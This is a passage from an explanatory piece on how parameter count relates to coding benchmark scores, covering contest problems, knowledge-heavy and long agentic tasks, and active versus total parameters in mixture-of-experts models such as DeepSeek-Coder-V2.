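A larger model doesn't necessarily score better on contest problems. Code Llama's tuned 70B version scores 72.0% on HumanEval, 31 points above the 7B version, but only 3.3% on LiveCodeBench, where the 7B version scores 7.1%. The two versions may have been tuned on different data, so these results may reflect tuning more than size.

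### Knowledge-heavy and long tasks

BigCodeBench tests recall of library functions and their arguments as well as programming skill. Between 7B and 32B, Qwen2.5-Coder gained twice as many points per tenfold increase in size on BigCodeBench as on HumanEval. That fits Li's argument, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because BigCodeBench is also harder than HumanEval, and the gain was even larger on LiveCodeBench, which depends much less on libraries.

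Li's seven levels of difficulty help explain the pattern. A tenfold increase in size added about 7 points on the easiest questions, 30 on the fourth level and 2 on the hardest. Most models could answer the easiest questions, and almost none could answer the hardest. Similarly, size strongly affects scores on a coding benchmark only when the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for the models being compared. HumanEval was in that range for models of a few billion parameters in 2024, and scores on contest problems still had plenty of room to rise at 32B.

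Size should matter more on long tasks because small differences in reliability compound. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 98%, they score almost the same on a one-step exercise. Over 30 steps that all have to succeed, the first finishes 21% of the time and the second 55%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the true gap may be smaller.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known test of longer coding tasks. It has 500 real problems from GitHub projects, and the model has to change the project's code so that its tests pass. Its scores are harder to compare by model size than HumanEval's, because a model usually works through agent software that opens files and runs tests, and a better agent can raise the score without any change to the model. Hui and colleagues' report on Qwen2.5-Coder has no SWE-bench scores, so it can't be used to estimate how much a tenfold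 increase in size raises scores on this kind of work.

The report's closest substitute is a set of 133 exercises from the coding tool Aider that require the model to edit files correctly. Tuned Qwen2.5-Coder solved 14.3% on the first try at 0.5B, 55.6% at 7B and 60.9% at 32B. The gains shrink at larger sizes, much as they do on HumanEval, probably because these exercises are also short. The evidence that size matters more on long tasks is therefore mostly indirect.

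### Active and total parameters

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design and have two parameter counts. Some of their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that the model uses for a single token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number active for each token determines how much arithmetic that token takes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, and its Lite version has 16 billion, of which 2.4 billion are active. The usual estimate of training compute should use the active count, because using the total would overstate DeepSeek-Coder-V2's compute about elevenfold.

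The effect of size also depends on whether we count total or active parameters. Going from the Lite version to the full one raised the base model's HumanEval score from 40.9% to 50.0%, which is 7.8 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, or 9.7 points per tenfold increase in active ones.

On programming tests, the active parameter count seems to be the better guide. In the comparison by Hui and colleagues, the tuned Lite version scored 16.3% on LiveCodeBench, between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The full version scored 27.9%, between the 14B and 32B versions, where one would expect a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 21 billion parameters to score. The match may be partly luck because the two families have different recipes.

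Total parameter count predicts factual knowledge better than active count does. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores on the factual questions, while active parameters explained 41%. This makes sense if the experts that are idle for one token hold facts the model needs for another. A mixture-of-experts model might therefore do better on coding tasks that require knowledge of libraries than we'd expect from its active count, though Li didn't test code.

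Neither total nor active parameter count predicts quality across training recipes. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists scores on a general index of model ability, with models stored at about 4 bits per parameter. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a Google model with 26 billion total and about 4 billion active parameters, takes 14 GB and scores 31. GLM-4.5-Air takes 57 GB, four times as much, and scores 23.
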